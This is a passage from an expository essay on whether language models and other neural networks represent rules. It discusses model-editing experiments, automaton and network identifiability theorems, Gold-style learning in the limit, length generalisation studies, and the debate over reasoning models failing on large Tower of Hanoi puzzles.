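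Whether the model has causal common factors is a separate question, which interventions can help to answer. Suppose three differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower all lead to the answer "Paris". If one mechanism produces all three answers, changing it should change all three, whereas if the model has memorised each answer separately, changing the mechanism for one should leave the other two alone. In either case, answers about the Brandenburg Gate should stay the same, because a change that altered every answer would show only that the model was broken.

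Budding relies mainly on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They first disrupted the model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Then they restored parts of the activity to their original values, one after another, to see which parts brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to certain middle layers, and within them to the components that process each token's vector separately.

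Meng and colleagues hypothesised that these components work like a memory that returns a value when given a key. Here the key is the vector at "Tower", the last token of the subject, and the value carries information about the tower, such as its location. To test this, they changed the weights so that the same key returned a new value, chosen to make the model answer "Rome". The edit usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding reports that after an edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

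Budding considers this compelling but preliminary evidence that the edited component was a causal common factor. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or altered unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units take part in many processes.

A little algebra helps to show what such an edit does. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the aim that most current methods share. If W is the set of weights, k the key and m the desired value, the editor looks for a change Δ that brings (W + Δ)k as close as possible to m while disturbing other facts as little as possible. Ignoring the other facts, the smallest change that works is

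Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k).

This changes the component's output for another input with key k′ by (m − Wk) × (k·k′)/(k·k). A paraphrase with the same key gets the full change, an input with a similar key gets most of it, and an input whose key is at right angles to k gets none. This supports Budding's idea that nearness can serve in place of an identical property, because the same weights treat nearby keys in nearly the same way.

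### What the edits leave open

The algebra also raises a difficulty for Budding's conclusion, because the edit will spread to inputs with similar keys regardless of what produced their answers before. Suppose an experimenter fitted Davies's hundred compartments with a device that intercepts every sentence containing "a" and announces that it is about Fred. All ten answers would change together, although the compartments behind the device were still separate, because the experimenter had added a common cause. An intervention can show that the system already had a common cause only if it acts on something the system was using.

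In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the editing experiments and found that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layers that causal tracing had identified. Changing an answer by editing a layer therefore doesn't reliably show that the model stores the fact there. Budding accepts that tracing may miss the relevant common factors, and suggests that they may span several layers, since networks often do the same job in more than one place.

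Causal tracing is better evidence than editing in one respect, because it restores activity that the model itself produced. But it tests each prompt separately, so establishing a common factor would also require showing that the same activity plays the same causal role across differently worded prompts.

Liu and colleagues studied what an edit puts into a model by testing nine editing methods on four datasets with two models, of seven and eight billion parameters. In one example, the model originally answers that the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is French, and the edit changes this to English. The edited model also continues "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The researchers then used the negative sentence as the edit, to teach the model that her language is not English. The model still tended to produce "English", whether or not the test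 prompt contained "not". All nine methods failed on negated prompts in all four datasets.

The result arises partly because these models process text from left to right, so the vector at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The two prompts therefore have the same key, and the edited component must respond identically to both. The edit seems to make the model more likely to output the word "English" whenever the name appears. An identical response would be fine if it supplied the fact that her language is English, since a speaker needs this fact to complete either sentence. The later layers would then have to combine it with "not".

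The negation test is weaker evidence against the edits if the unedited models handle "not" poorly, because a model that tends to ignore the word would fail even with a perfect edit. The study's second test is harder to dismiss. The edited models did much worse when asked whether it is true or false that Darrieux's mother language is English than when they only had to complete the sentence. A real change to a stored fact should affect both answers.

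These findings cast doubt on what the shared cause represents, but they don't remove Budding's evidence that there is one, at least after the edit. A link from a name to a word would carry over to most paraphrases, because they contain the name and require the same word. Evans's state for "a" does more, since it combines with each of the ten predicates to give a different judgement. The Brandenburg Gate example is some evidence that the model combines information in this way, because it answered with something other than the edited word, but a general association with Berlin might also explain that answer.

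Nearness may be too weak a condition. A program could store thousands of sentences with their answers and reply to a new sentence with the answer stored for the nearest one. The program would treat similar inputs similarly, but each would depend on its own entry. Nearness therefore cannot replace evidence of a common mechanism, and Budding does not claim that it can. Words with opposite meanings may also have similar vectors, because they tend to occur in the same contexts, so nearness can group inputs that a rule should separate.

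Later in 2025, in the doctoral dissertation *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding used James Woodward's theory of causal explanation to develop stricter criteria for these experiments. Budding called for surgical interventions, which show how a system's output depends on particular variables inside it. Budding then assessed two methods from the technical literature and concluded that at least one identifies tacit knowledge in current language models, though the evidence remains preliminary.

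## What complete behaviour would determine

Evans's two speakers agree about all hundred sentences and differ only internally. For several kinds of machine, including some neural networks, mathematicians have proved how much two machines can differ internally while giving the same answers. These theorems assume that we know every answer the machine would give, and they don't address Kripke's question of what makes an answer correct.

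Most of the results can be illustrated with one task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The answer is yes for 0110 and no for 0111, and a string with no 1s counts as even. The strings have no maximum length.

### The smallest machine

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the next symbol determine which state it enters. Two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", are enough for our task. The machine starts in "even so far", changes state at every 1 and keeps the same state at every 0. Its state at the end of the string gives the answer.

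Another automaton counts the 1s modulo 4. It has states 0, 1, 2 and 3, moves to the next state at every 1, and returns from 3 to 0. It accepts a string if it finishes in state 0 or 2. The two machines accept the same strings, so we cannot tell which one we have even from its complete behaviour.

Complete behaviour does determine what the two machines have in common. Suppose the task is to tell whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. A machine must be in different states after reading 1 and after reading 11, because the correct answers differ if the strings end there. After 11 and 0000, the correct answer is the same whatever follows, so the machine does not need to distinguish them. Sorting all possible openings in this way produces two groups, those with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that a finite automaton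 can do a task of this kind only if the number of groups is finite. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

Any larger automaton for the same task must also keep the groups apart. In the four-state counter, states 0 and 2 both mean that the number of 1s so far is even, and merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives the two-state machine. We can therefore infer from behaviour alone that every automaton for this task tracks whether the number of 1s is even, but not whether it tracks anything more. The four-state counter, for example, also records the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by four.

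The inference also assumes that the machine reads from left to right and cannot look back. A transformer receives the whole string at once, so it could check whether each half contains an even number of 1s and answer yes if both do or neither does. For a string of sixteen symbols, this procedure never has to compute whether the first eleven contain an even number of 1s. The smallest automaton is unique among automata, but other kinds of machine can give the same answers.

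### How many tests are enough

Edward Moore asked in 1956 what an experimenter could learn about a sealed automaton by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. The answer depends heavily on whether the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states.

If no two states of an r-state machine behave alike, any two can be told apart with a test of at most r − 1 symbols, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*. To compare an unknown machine with our two-state machine, we can treat the pair as one machine that may start in either half. If the unknown machine has at most k states, the pair has at most k + 2, so any disagreement appears on some string of at most k + 1 symbols. When k is 2, a two-state machine that is right on all fifteen strings of at most three symbols, including the empty one, is therefore right on every string.

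Without a limit on the number of states, no amount of testing is enough. For example, a machine can be correct for strings of up to 40 symbols and give the opposite answer for longer ones. It needs 83 states: one for the start, two for each length from 1 to 40, and two for everything longer. It passes all 2.2 trillion possible tests of up to 40 symbols. Testing strings of up to 1,000 symbols would reveal its errors but miss those of a similar machine that first goes wrong at 1,001.

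Moore proved that for every machine and every finite set of experiments, some other machine would have given the same results, although further experiments could tell the two apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that observations can therefore put a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a light that one button turns on and another turns off. After an hour of experiments the light seems to need only two states, but it may do something different if somebody presses the "on" button four times in a row.

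Engineers use a version of Moore's positive result to test real devices. Chow and Vasilevskii's W-method generates a finite list of tests from a specification. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), a device that passes them all and has no more states than the specification must match it on all of infinitely many inputs. But the list can grow very quickly with the number of extra states the device might have. By the formula in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), each extra state multiplies the bound on the number of tests by the number of input symbols. Our faulty machine has two input symbols and 81 extra states, so allowing for those states would multiply the bound by 2^81, or about 2.4 × 10^24.

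A neural network on a real computer also has finitely many states, so a finite set of tests would be enough in principle. But even the small network described earlier could have up to 2^1,600 states, so nobody could run them all. We also know that limit only because we know how the network stores its numbers, so the conclusion depends on a fact about the machine's internals, as it did for Shieber's judge.

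One might instead choose the smallest machine that has passed the tests so far. This would rightly favour two states over 83, but it can also select the wrong machine. If no test string contained more than one 1, a machine that only checked for 1s would pass every test, and it too needs just two states. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, prove that a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data may settle on a shortcut that fails on other inputs.

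### When a function fixes the weights

For one kind of neural network, complete behaviour determines almost everything about the weights. Héctor Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. With a single input x, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙ tanh(bₙx + cₙ).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight b, an outgoing weight a and a constant c, and the output has a constant d.

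A network with two hidden units can do our task for strings of two symbols, if x is the number of 1s:

f(x) = tanh(10x − 5) − tanh(10x − 15) − 1.

The result is close to −1 when x is 0 or 2 and close to 1 when x is 1, so a negative output means "even" and a positive one means "odd". We can list the two units in either order without changing the function. We can also reverse the signs of a, b and c for either unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). These changes give eight versions of the same network, and a network with n units has n! × 2^n versions.

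Sussmann proved that no other network with equally few units computes the same function, provided the network is irreducible. As Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, sets it out, this requires three things:

- Every hidden unit affects the output, so no a is zero.
- Every hidden unit responds to the input, so no b is zero.
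- No two units have the same b and c, or the same b and c with both signs reversed.

Observing a function on only some of its inputs can be enough to determine it. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, note that if two such networks agree on any open interval of inputs, however short, they agree on all inputs. This is because tanh is so smooth that its values on a short interval determine its values everywhere. Two such networks therefore cannot match exactly over a range and then differ beyond it, the way our 83-state machine does after 40 symbols.

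These strong conclusions require exact outputs over a continuous range of inputs. But a string always contains a whole number of 1s, and we see the network only at x = 0, 1 and 2, usually only whether the output is positive or negative. Changing 10x − 5 to 12x − 6 would leave all three answers correct. To recover the weights, we would have to measure f at values such as 0.5, which have no meaning in the task. We therefore learn much less from correct answers about strings than Sussmann's theorem might suggest.

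Measurement error is a further problem, because networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function. Bioli and colleagues showed that there is some protection against this, proving that if the functions of a sequence of networks approach that of an irreducible network with the same number of hidden units, their weights stay bounded. The result doesn't establish how accurate an experimenter's measurements have to be.

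### Redundant units

Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the network, with the same incoming weight and constant as the first. The first unit had an outgoing weight of 1, which we can now divide between the two copies as 0.3 and 0.7, or as 5 and −4. We can vary this split continuously without changing the function, so no experiment on the inputs and outputs could show how much either copy contributes.

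We could also add a pair of units that respond to a different feature of the input and cancel each other out. A probe could find that feature in the network's activity, even though it would have no effect on the answer. So unless we assume that the network is irreducible, its complete behaviour doesn't determine what it computes on the way to the answer.

Farrugia-Roberts showed that all the weight settings that give a reducible network the same function form a connected set, so the weights can move gradually from any of these settings to any other without changing any of the network's outputs. If the function needs no more than half of the available units, a path of seven straight segments is always enough.

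If we picked a network's weights at random from a continuous range, the chance of getting a reducible network would be zero. But training doesn't pick weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts points out that it may favour networks that need fewer units than they have. A theorem that holds for almost all networks may therefore not cover the ones that training produces.

### Deeper networks and transformers

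*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extends Sussmann's result to tanh networks with several hidden layers. Its conditions hold for almost all networks but exclude some, such as those in which certain weights are in simple ratios to one another.

Many later networks use a different unit, the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is a whole region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights, except for the order and scale of the units. (Doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.) They also found regions where no unit can be removed but the weights can still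 vary in other ways without changing the function, so having no spare units does not guarantee that a ReLU network's weights can be recovered.

Each attention layer in a transformer scores every pair of tokens using the product of two matrices, called the query and key matrices. We can multiply one by any invertible matrix and adjust the other to keep the scores the same, so even complete behaviour cannot determine the two matrices separately. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, found that complete behaviour almost always determines their product in stacks of attention layers with one set of scores per layer. It also determines the combined effect of the matrices that carry information from the tokens to the output.

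In the exceptional cases, one layer makes all the tokens identical. The scores in later layers can then take any values without affecting the output. Konda gives an example in which no test of inputs and outputs could show even whether a later layer's scores are all zero. Konda notes that this matters when someone uses behavioural tests to support a safety claim that depends on a model's internal computation.

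Even when recovery is possible in principle, it may be hopeless in practice. In Konda's networks, each layer roughly cubes small differences between tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. Konda measured the difficulty by the highest order of derivative of the function, taken where all inputs are zero, needed to detect changes in the last layer's scores. That order is 3 for one layer, 7 for two, 19 for three and 55 for four. The differences may fade more slowly in ordinary transformers, which, unlike Konda's networks, add each layer's output to its input.

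Other results cover attention layers closer to those in real models. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) covers a layer with several attention heads, each with its own scores. The layer's function determines the heads once we merge any with identical scores, since only their total effect is visible. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) describes all the equivalent weights for a layer in which several heads share some of their matrices. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models have the same behaviour, then under certain assumptions we can turn one's final-layer activity into the other's by multiplying by an invertible matrix and adding a constant. This is useful for probes, but it doesn't show how each model arrived at that activity.

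### From weights to an algorithm

Even if we recovered the weights perfectly, we would have only what the engineers who trained the network can already read. Sussmann's theorem is about which weights produce a given function. To answer Quine's question about equivalent sets of rules, we would also need a way to tell which rules a set of weights implements.

In the two-unit network, one unit switches when the number of 1s passes a half, the other switches when it passes one and a half, and the output is positive only between the two thresholds. Handling longer strings this way would require another threshold for each extra symbol, whereas the two-state automaton applies the same step to every symbol. So two machines can agree on every string of two symbols even though only one has a procedure that extends to three.

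The theorem also assumes that we know what kind of network we have. An irreducible tanh network is unique among networks of its own type, just as the smallest automaton is unique among automata. Someone who had only the answers could not use either result to work out whether an automaton or a network produced them.

### Learning a language from examples

So far we have mostly assumed complete behaviour, but a learner has seen only finitely many examples at any time. Gold's 1967 result concerns whether such a learner can still eventually settle on the right language. In Gold's model, a teacher chooses a language from a list the learner knows and presents its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language but never finds out whether the guess was right. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

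Let E be the language of all strings with an even number of 1s, and let E₂, E₄, E₆ and so on be the languages that also limit the number of 1s to two, four, six and so on. The teacher starts with strings from E₂. If the learner never guesses E₂, the teacher can keep to that language for ever and the learner fails. Once the learner guesses E₂, the teacher adds strings from E₄ until the learner guesses E₄, then strings from E₆, and so on. If the learner guesses each language in turn, the teacher eventually names every string in E, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on E.

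Finite automata can recognise all of these languages, so Gold's result shows that learning can fail even when the languages are very simple. The example also bears on the dispute about competence, because a speaker of E₂ is like someone whose grammar allows only two embedded clauses, and examples from that speaker would never show whether the limit belongs to the grammar.

Gold requires the learner to succeed even when the teacher presents examples in the worst possible order and never corrects a mistake. Under that requirement, correct examples alone are not enough, so a successful learner needs corrections, helpful examples or a narrower list of possible languages. Because the requirement is so strict, the result doesn't show that children or networks cannot learn a language from ordinary speech or text.

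### Producing new strings without knowing the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's teacher but made the learner's task easier. From some point on, every string the learner produces must belong to the language and be one the teacher has not yet listed, but the learner no longer has to name the language.

Producing new valid strings is trivial for E and its restricted versions. A learner that has seen 11 can output 110, then 1100, then 11000, because adding 0s never makes a string invalid in any of these languages. It can continue forever without learning whether the number of 1s is limited.

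Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some learner can do this for any list of infinite languages, even if the list is infinite. The learner must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. A learner can fail if it takes the first language that fits the examples and keeps it until an example rules it out. If that language contains the true one and some further strings, no correct example will ever rule it out, and the learner may keep producing wrong strings.

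The learner in the proof searches for a language that fits all the examples and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call such a language critical. The true language eventually becomes critical and remains so, because the examples rule out every earlier language that doesn't contain it. Any critical language further down the list must then lie inside the true one. At each step the learner considers one more language and produces a string from the last critical one found so far. Once the true language is critical and the learner has reached it on the list, every string it produces is valid, although the learner cannot detect when this happens.

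*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) explains that if the list of possible languages is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough to generate new valid strings, whichever language the teacher chose. But no fixed number is always enough to identify the language. If the possible languages are E (the strings with an even number of 1s) and the set of all strings, a learner that has seen a million strings from E still can't rule out that the next will have an odd number of 1s.

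The learner keeps its output valid by leaving out part of the true language. The part it uses may be small, and may keep shrinking as the examples accumulate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner must always give up breadth in this way. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) found that for a large family of language models the trade-off is usually unavoidable, because covering the whole language brings back the difficulty of identifying it.

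This weakens one step in the argument from productivity. Someone who can produce valid new sentences without end may represent a rule for only part of the language. But the result doesn't support the idea that they could manage without rules, since the learner in the proof has a procedure for checking membership in every language on its list. Speakers also understand sentences that other people choose, and a learner that can only add 0s to 11 couldn't tell whether 1111 belongs to the language. Passing a test of understanding is therefore better evidence that someone represents the whole rule than passing a test of production.

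### Accurate directions and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the idea behind the Myhill-Nerode theorem into a test for trained models. The test applies when an automaton can describe the domain, as with the positions in a board game or the intersections of a city. They began by showing why the usual check, whether a model's next move is legal, can be misleading. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses a column at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are seldom full.

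Their own tests use longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both, as our two-state machine does after 11 and 0000. If they lead to different states, the model should recognise the continuations that are possible after one and not the other. The researchers call the first requirement compression and the second distinction.

They applied the tests to transformers that learned to give directions in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each model received a starting point and a destination and produced a series of moves such as "north" and "east". One was trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random journeys. All three models did very well by ordinary standards.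 Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Next move legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random journeys | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

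The figures for legal moves are rounded, and none of the models was perfect. The probe results suggest that the models represented their current location, but the compression scores show that they often failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. The low distinction scores are weaker evidence of a faulty map, because a model trained only on shortest routes may give legal turns a low probability when they are roundabout. That explanation doesn't apply to the model trained on random journeys, which still failed the compression test half the time.

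The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map implied by this third model's directions, using 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

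The difference affected how well the models handled detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves of the model trained on shortest routes with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% of moves replaced, it fell to 8%. For the model trained on random journeys, 97% of routes were valid even when half of the moves were replaced, presumably because random journeys had given it more practice at continuing from unexpected places.

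Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in models of the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificial games did well. They also tested language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 21%.

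All of these tests use only outputs, so they reveal failures of behaviour that the usual measures had missed. A model that passed them perfectly would allow exactly the right continuations, but it could still be like either the two-state machine or the four-state counter. The counter allows the same continuations after 11 and 1111, although it is in a different state after each.

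## Whether trained networks carry a rule beyond their training range

A small transformer that He and Wu trained to reverse binary strings of at most 40 symbols made no errors on strings of 40. It had not simply stored its examples, because there are about a trillion binary strings of that length. But it did no better than guessing on strings of 50. So before asking which rule explains a network's unbounded ability, we need evidence that the network has such an ability.

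### Why longer inputs are a harder test

A network could take a shortcut in addition by storing a separate list of single-column sums for each column it saw in training. It would pass every test on new problems of a familiar length, and only a longer problem would distinguish it from a network that reuses one list for every column.

Longer tests are still finite. He and Wu prove that if a network's answers depend on a coordinate, such as position, then for every training size there is another network that behaves identically up to that size and differently on some longer input. A network that adds correctly up to 5,000 digits may therefore have a counterpart that fails at 5,001. However, training on only three-digit sums would not have built a part that detects the 5,001st column, so an abrupt change there is unlikely, although rounding errors could still build up gradually.

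Preferring simple rules doesn't always help a learner generalise beyond its training range. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a learner has to recognise strings made of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. It trains on all strings of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits every training case and can be shorter than a rule that compares the number of 0s with the number of 1s. A learner that looks for the shortest rule may therefore choose the first one and reject 000111.

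Longer examples make the list less attractive because it grows while the general rule does not. For strings of up to 200 symbols, the list would need 100 entries containing 10,100 symbols in total. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) separates the effects of more examples and longer ones. More examples make it more certain that the learner has the right function on familiar lengths, while longer ones determine how far it will extrapolate. For one language, with test strings five times longer than the training strings, lengthening the training strings required much less text than adding more of them.

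### Shortcuts that work up to a fixed length

In 2022 Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that a shallow transformer can imitate a finite automaton on strings up to a fixed length without processing the symbols one at a time. Suppose the task is again to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s. One layer could check each pair of neighbouring symbols, the next could combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Four layers would cover 16 symbols and twenty would cover about a million, but no fixed number of layers would cover every length.

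Another shortcut is to count the 1s and look up the count in a stored list of which counts are even. For strings of 16 symbols, the list needs only 17 entries, while a table of whole inputs would need 65,536. The shortcut still fails when a longer string contains more 1s than the list covers.

Networks can take shortcuts even when their training includes the intermediate steps of an algorithm. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes a standard network trained to sort lists of 16 numbers. Its training targets included the steps of insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and moves it left to its place among those already sorted. The researchers applied the network's output stage to its internal activity after every step. For 32 of 64 lists, this gave the fully sorted order after four steps, although insertion sort never finished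 before the fourteenth. The network also predicted the intermediate steps poorly. This is good evidence that it wasn't following insertion sort, though it doesn't identify the method it did use.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers extend a task to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program can solve it at every length. RASP-L is a programming language whose operations suit a transformer. In 2025 Huang and colleagues proved a version of this conjecture for C-RASP, a related language in which a program can get information about earlier symbols only by counting them.

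C-RASP programs can determine whether a string contains more a's than b's by comparing two counts. They can also determine whether brackets balance by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. But no C-RASP program can determine whether a string has an even number of 1s. The 2025 proof assumes an ideal learner that picks the simplest transformer that fits every input up to some length. It shows that this learner eventually succeeds, but not how long the training inputs must be.

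Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even when the program has only two layers of counting. Their reasoning connects the problem to equations:

1. If we could calculate such a length, we could find out whether two programs always agree by running both on every string up to that length.
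2. For any equation in whole numbers, there is a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different symbols solve the equation.
3. Comparing this program with one that accepts nothing would therefore tell us whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

For each program size, some test length is sufficient, because there are only finitely many programs of that size, but this length grows faster than any computable function. For automata, limiting the number of states also limits the test length needed. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a computable length is enough, although it can grow exponentially with program size. These are worst cases, and a simple task such as comparing two counts may need only short examples.

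In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) examined how well such theories predict what happens in training. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. For each task, they trained 27 designs five times each, and counted the task as solved if any one trained network scored above 90% at every size. C-RASP predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any of the six other theories. One of its errors was on a task that requires finding the relevant earlier symbol and retrieving information from there, which attention can do well but C-RASP has no good way to do.

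Training may not find a program that solves the task, even if one exists. For brackets nested to any depth, only one run of one design succeeded up to 256. When the task was to tell whether a string had an even or odd number of 1s, the networks failed to fit their training data. Their accuracy on strings of eight symbols was between 50% and 59%, although a table of 256 entries would have covered every such string. That failure is evidence about the training process, but very little evidence about whether a transformer could represent the rule.

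### What a network can read

He and Wu trace many failures to what a network uses to compute its answer. For example, one network might reverse a string by storing each symbol under its position, so any position beyond 40 is outside its training range. Another might add one to a counter for each symbol it reads and subtract one for each symbol it outputs. At each output, it retrieves the symbol it stored when the counter last had its current value. It uses the counter only to check whether two values match.

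He and Wu call such a match a coincidence. At every length, two values either match or differ, while the values themselves keep growing. The reversing network can be in only eight situations, depending on whether it is reading input or producing output, which symbol it receives and which it finds. All eight occur in strings of two symbols.

He and Wu built a machine on this principle, whose memory consists of counters that repeat in cycles. They designed the memory and trained only the controller that operates it. They compared the machine with transformers and LSTMs, which are networks that read one symbol at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. They trained all the models on inputs of length 1 to 40 across fifteen tasks, including reversing and duplicating strings and adding binary numbers.

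| Network | Runs at least 99% correct near length 40 | Of these, runs at least 99% correct on average from 41 to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter machine | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer | 19 | 0 |

A test on the lengths used in training would have given all 68 runs nearly the same score. The LSTMs succeeded only on tasks that need a fixed amount of memory. But the comparison favours the counter machine, because its designers gave it the kind of memory that the longer tasks require. The transformers were also small, and Altabaa and colleagues found some that generalised beyond their training range on other tasks.

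In one experiment, He and Wu gave their machine's controller a coordinate, the number of the current step. On reversal, duplication and a task that uses a stack, the trained controller made almost no use of it, and the machine stayed exact at length 500. On modular arithmetic, the controller did use it. When He and Wu gave short inputs the step numbers of long ones, between 33% and 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. They could therefore detect this dependence using short inputs, but only by changing the step numbers the controller received.

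They also replaced the counters after training. Machines trained on strings of at most five symbols could reverse a string of a million once they had large enough counters. With counters that repeat after 60 steps, the first 60 answers should in theory be right, along with half the rest by chance. For a string of 500 symbols, this gives (60 + 220)/500, or 56%. Across the counters they tried, the measured accuracy was within 0.27 percentage points of the prediction on average. Replacing the memory changes how long a string the machine can reverse without changing the controller's rule, so the distinction between competence and performance has a physical basis here.

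After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, the machine had learned a real case of quus, a function that agreed with addition on those sums and departed from it on longer ones. Training on up to twenty symbols almost removed the difference, and the machine then got at least 99.2% of sums of two 100-bit numbers exactly right. He and Wu think that reliance on coincidences answers Kripke, because a rule of this kind is a finite table and adding small numbers already uses all of it. Like Warren's single-step dispositions, such a table can determine what the machine will do with larger numbers, but not which of its answers would be mistakes.

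Hiding information can also help an ordinary transformer handle longer inputs. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a six-layer network to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One had access to the full record of its working, and the other only to the subproblem it was solving. On the longest records within the training range, both were right 99.6% of the time. On records one and a half to two times longer than that range, the version with the full record fell to 14.2%, while the other stayed at 99.6%. A network with access to the full record can learn to copy an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer in training.

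Other networks have generalised to much longer inputs, with more help from their designers. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a network that performs insertion sort using six fixed roles, such as "the number now moving left". After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128. But the researchers supplied the result of each comparison between neighbouring numbers, and they trained one component to signal when a number had reached its place. Without that training, the network sorted no lists, even of length 16. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) trained a network that applies one local rule at every position. It learned addition from 16-digit numbers and was 100% correct at a million digits.

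In all these cases, people built in some of what makes the rule unbounded, such as a loop or a step that is the same everywhere. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue more generally that a model is right outside its training range only if it computes a representation "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. For example, a common kind of network can fit a curve closely within its training range but continues in a straight line beyond it.

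Their claim is plausible for success on every possible input, but a good shortcut may be enough for inputs up to some large finite size. Structural equivalence also can't require identical steps, since adding one column at a time and adding three digits at a time both give the exact sum.

### Puzzles of growing size

Large language models don't have a clear training range, because nobody outside the companies that train them knows all the text they learned from. In 2025 a dispute began over whether these models follow general procedures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle, in increasing sizes, to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller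 one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues tried each model 25 times at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also started to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

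*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models had the solution but cut long lists of moves short, sometimes with the note "to avoid making this too long". They could also write a short recursive program for the puzzle. But the output limit alone cannot explain the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, the final list for nine disks needs only about 5,000 tokens, and most models failed with fewer disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached that limit.

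Occasional errors could explain much of the collapse, because they add up over many moves, as they do in long sums. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve a five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time, an eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) about 8% of the time, and a ten-disk puzzle almost never. A small, constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse on a graph that counts disks instead of moves. It would not explain why the models wrote out less reasoning for harder puzzles.

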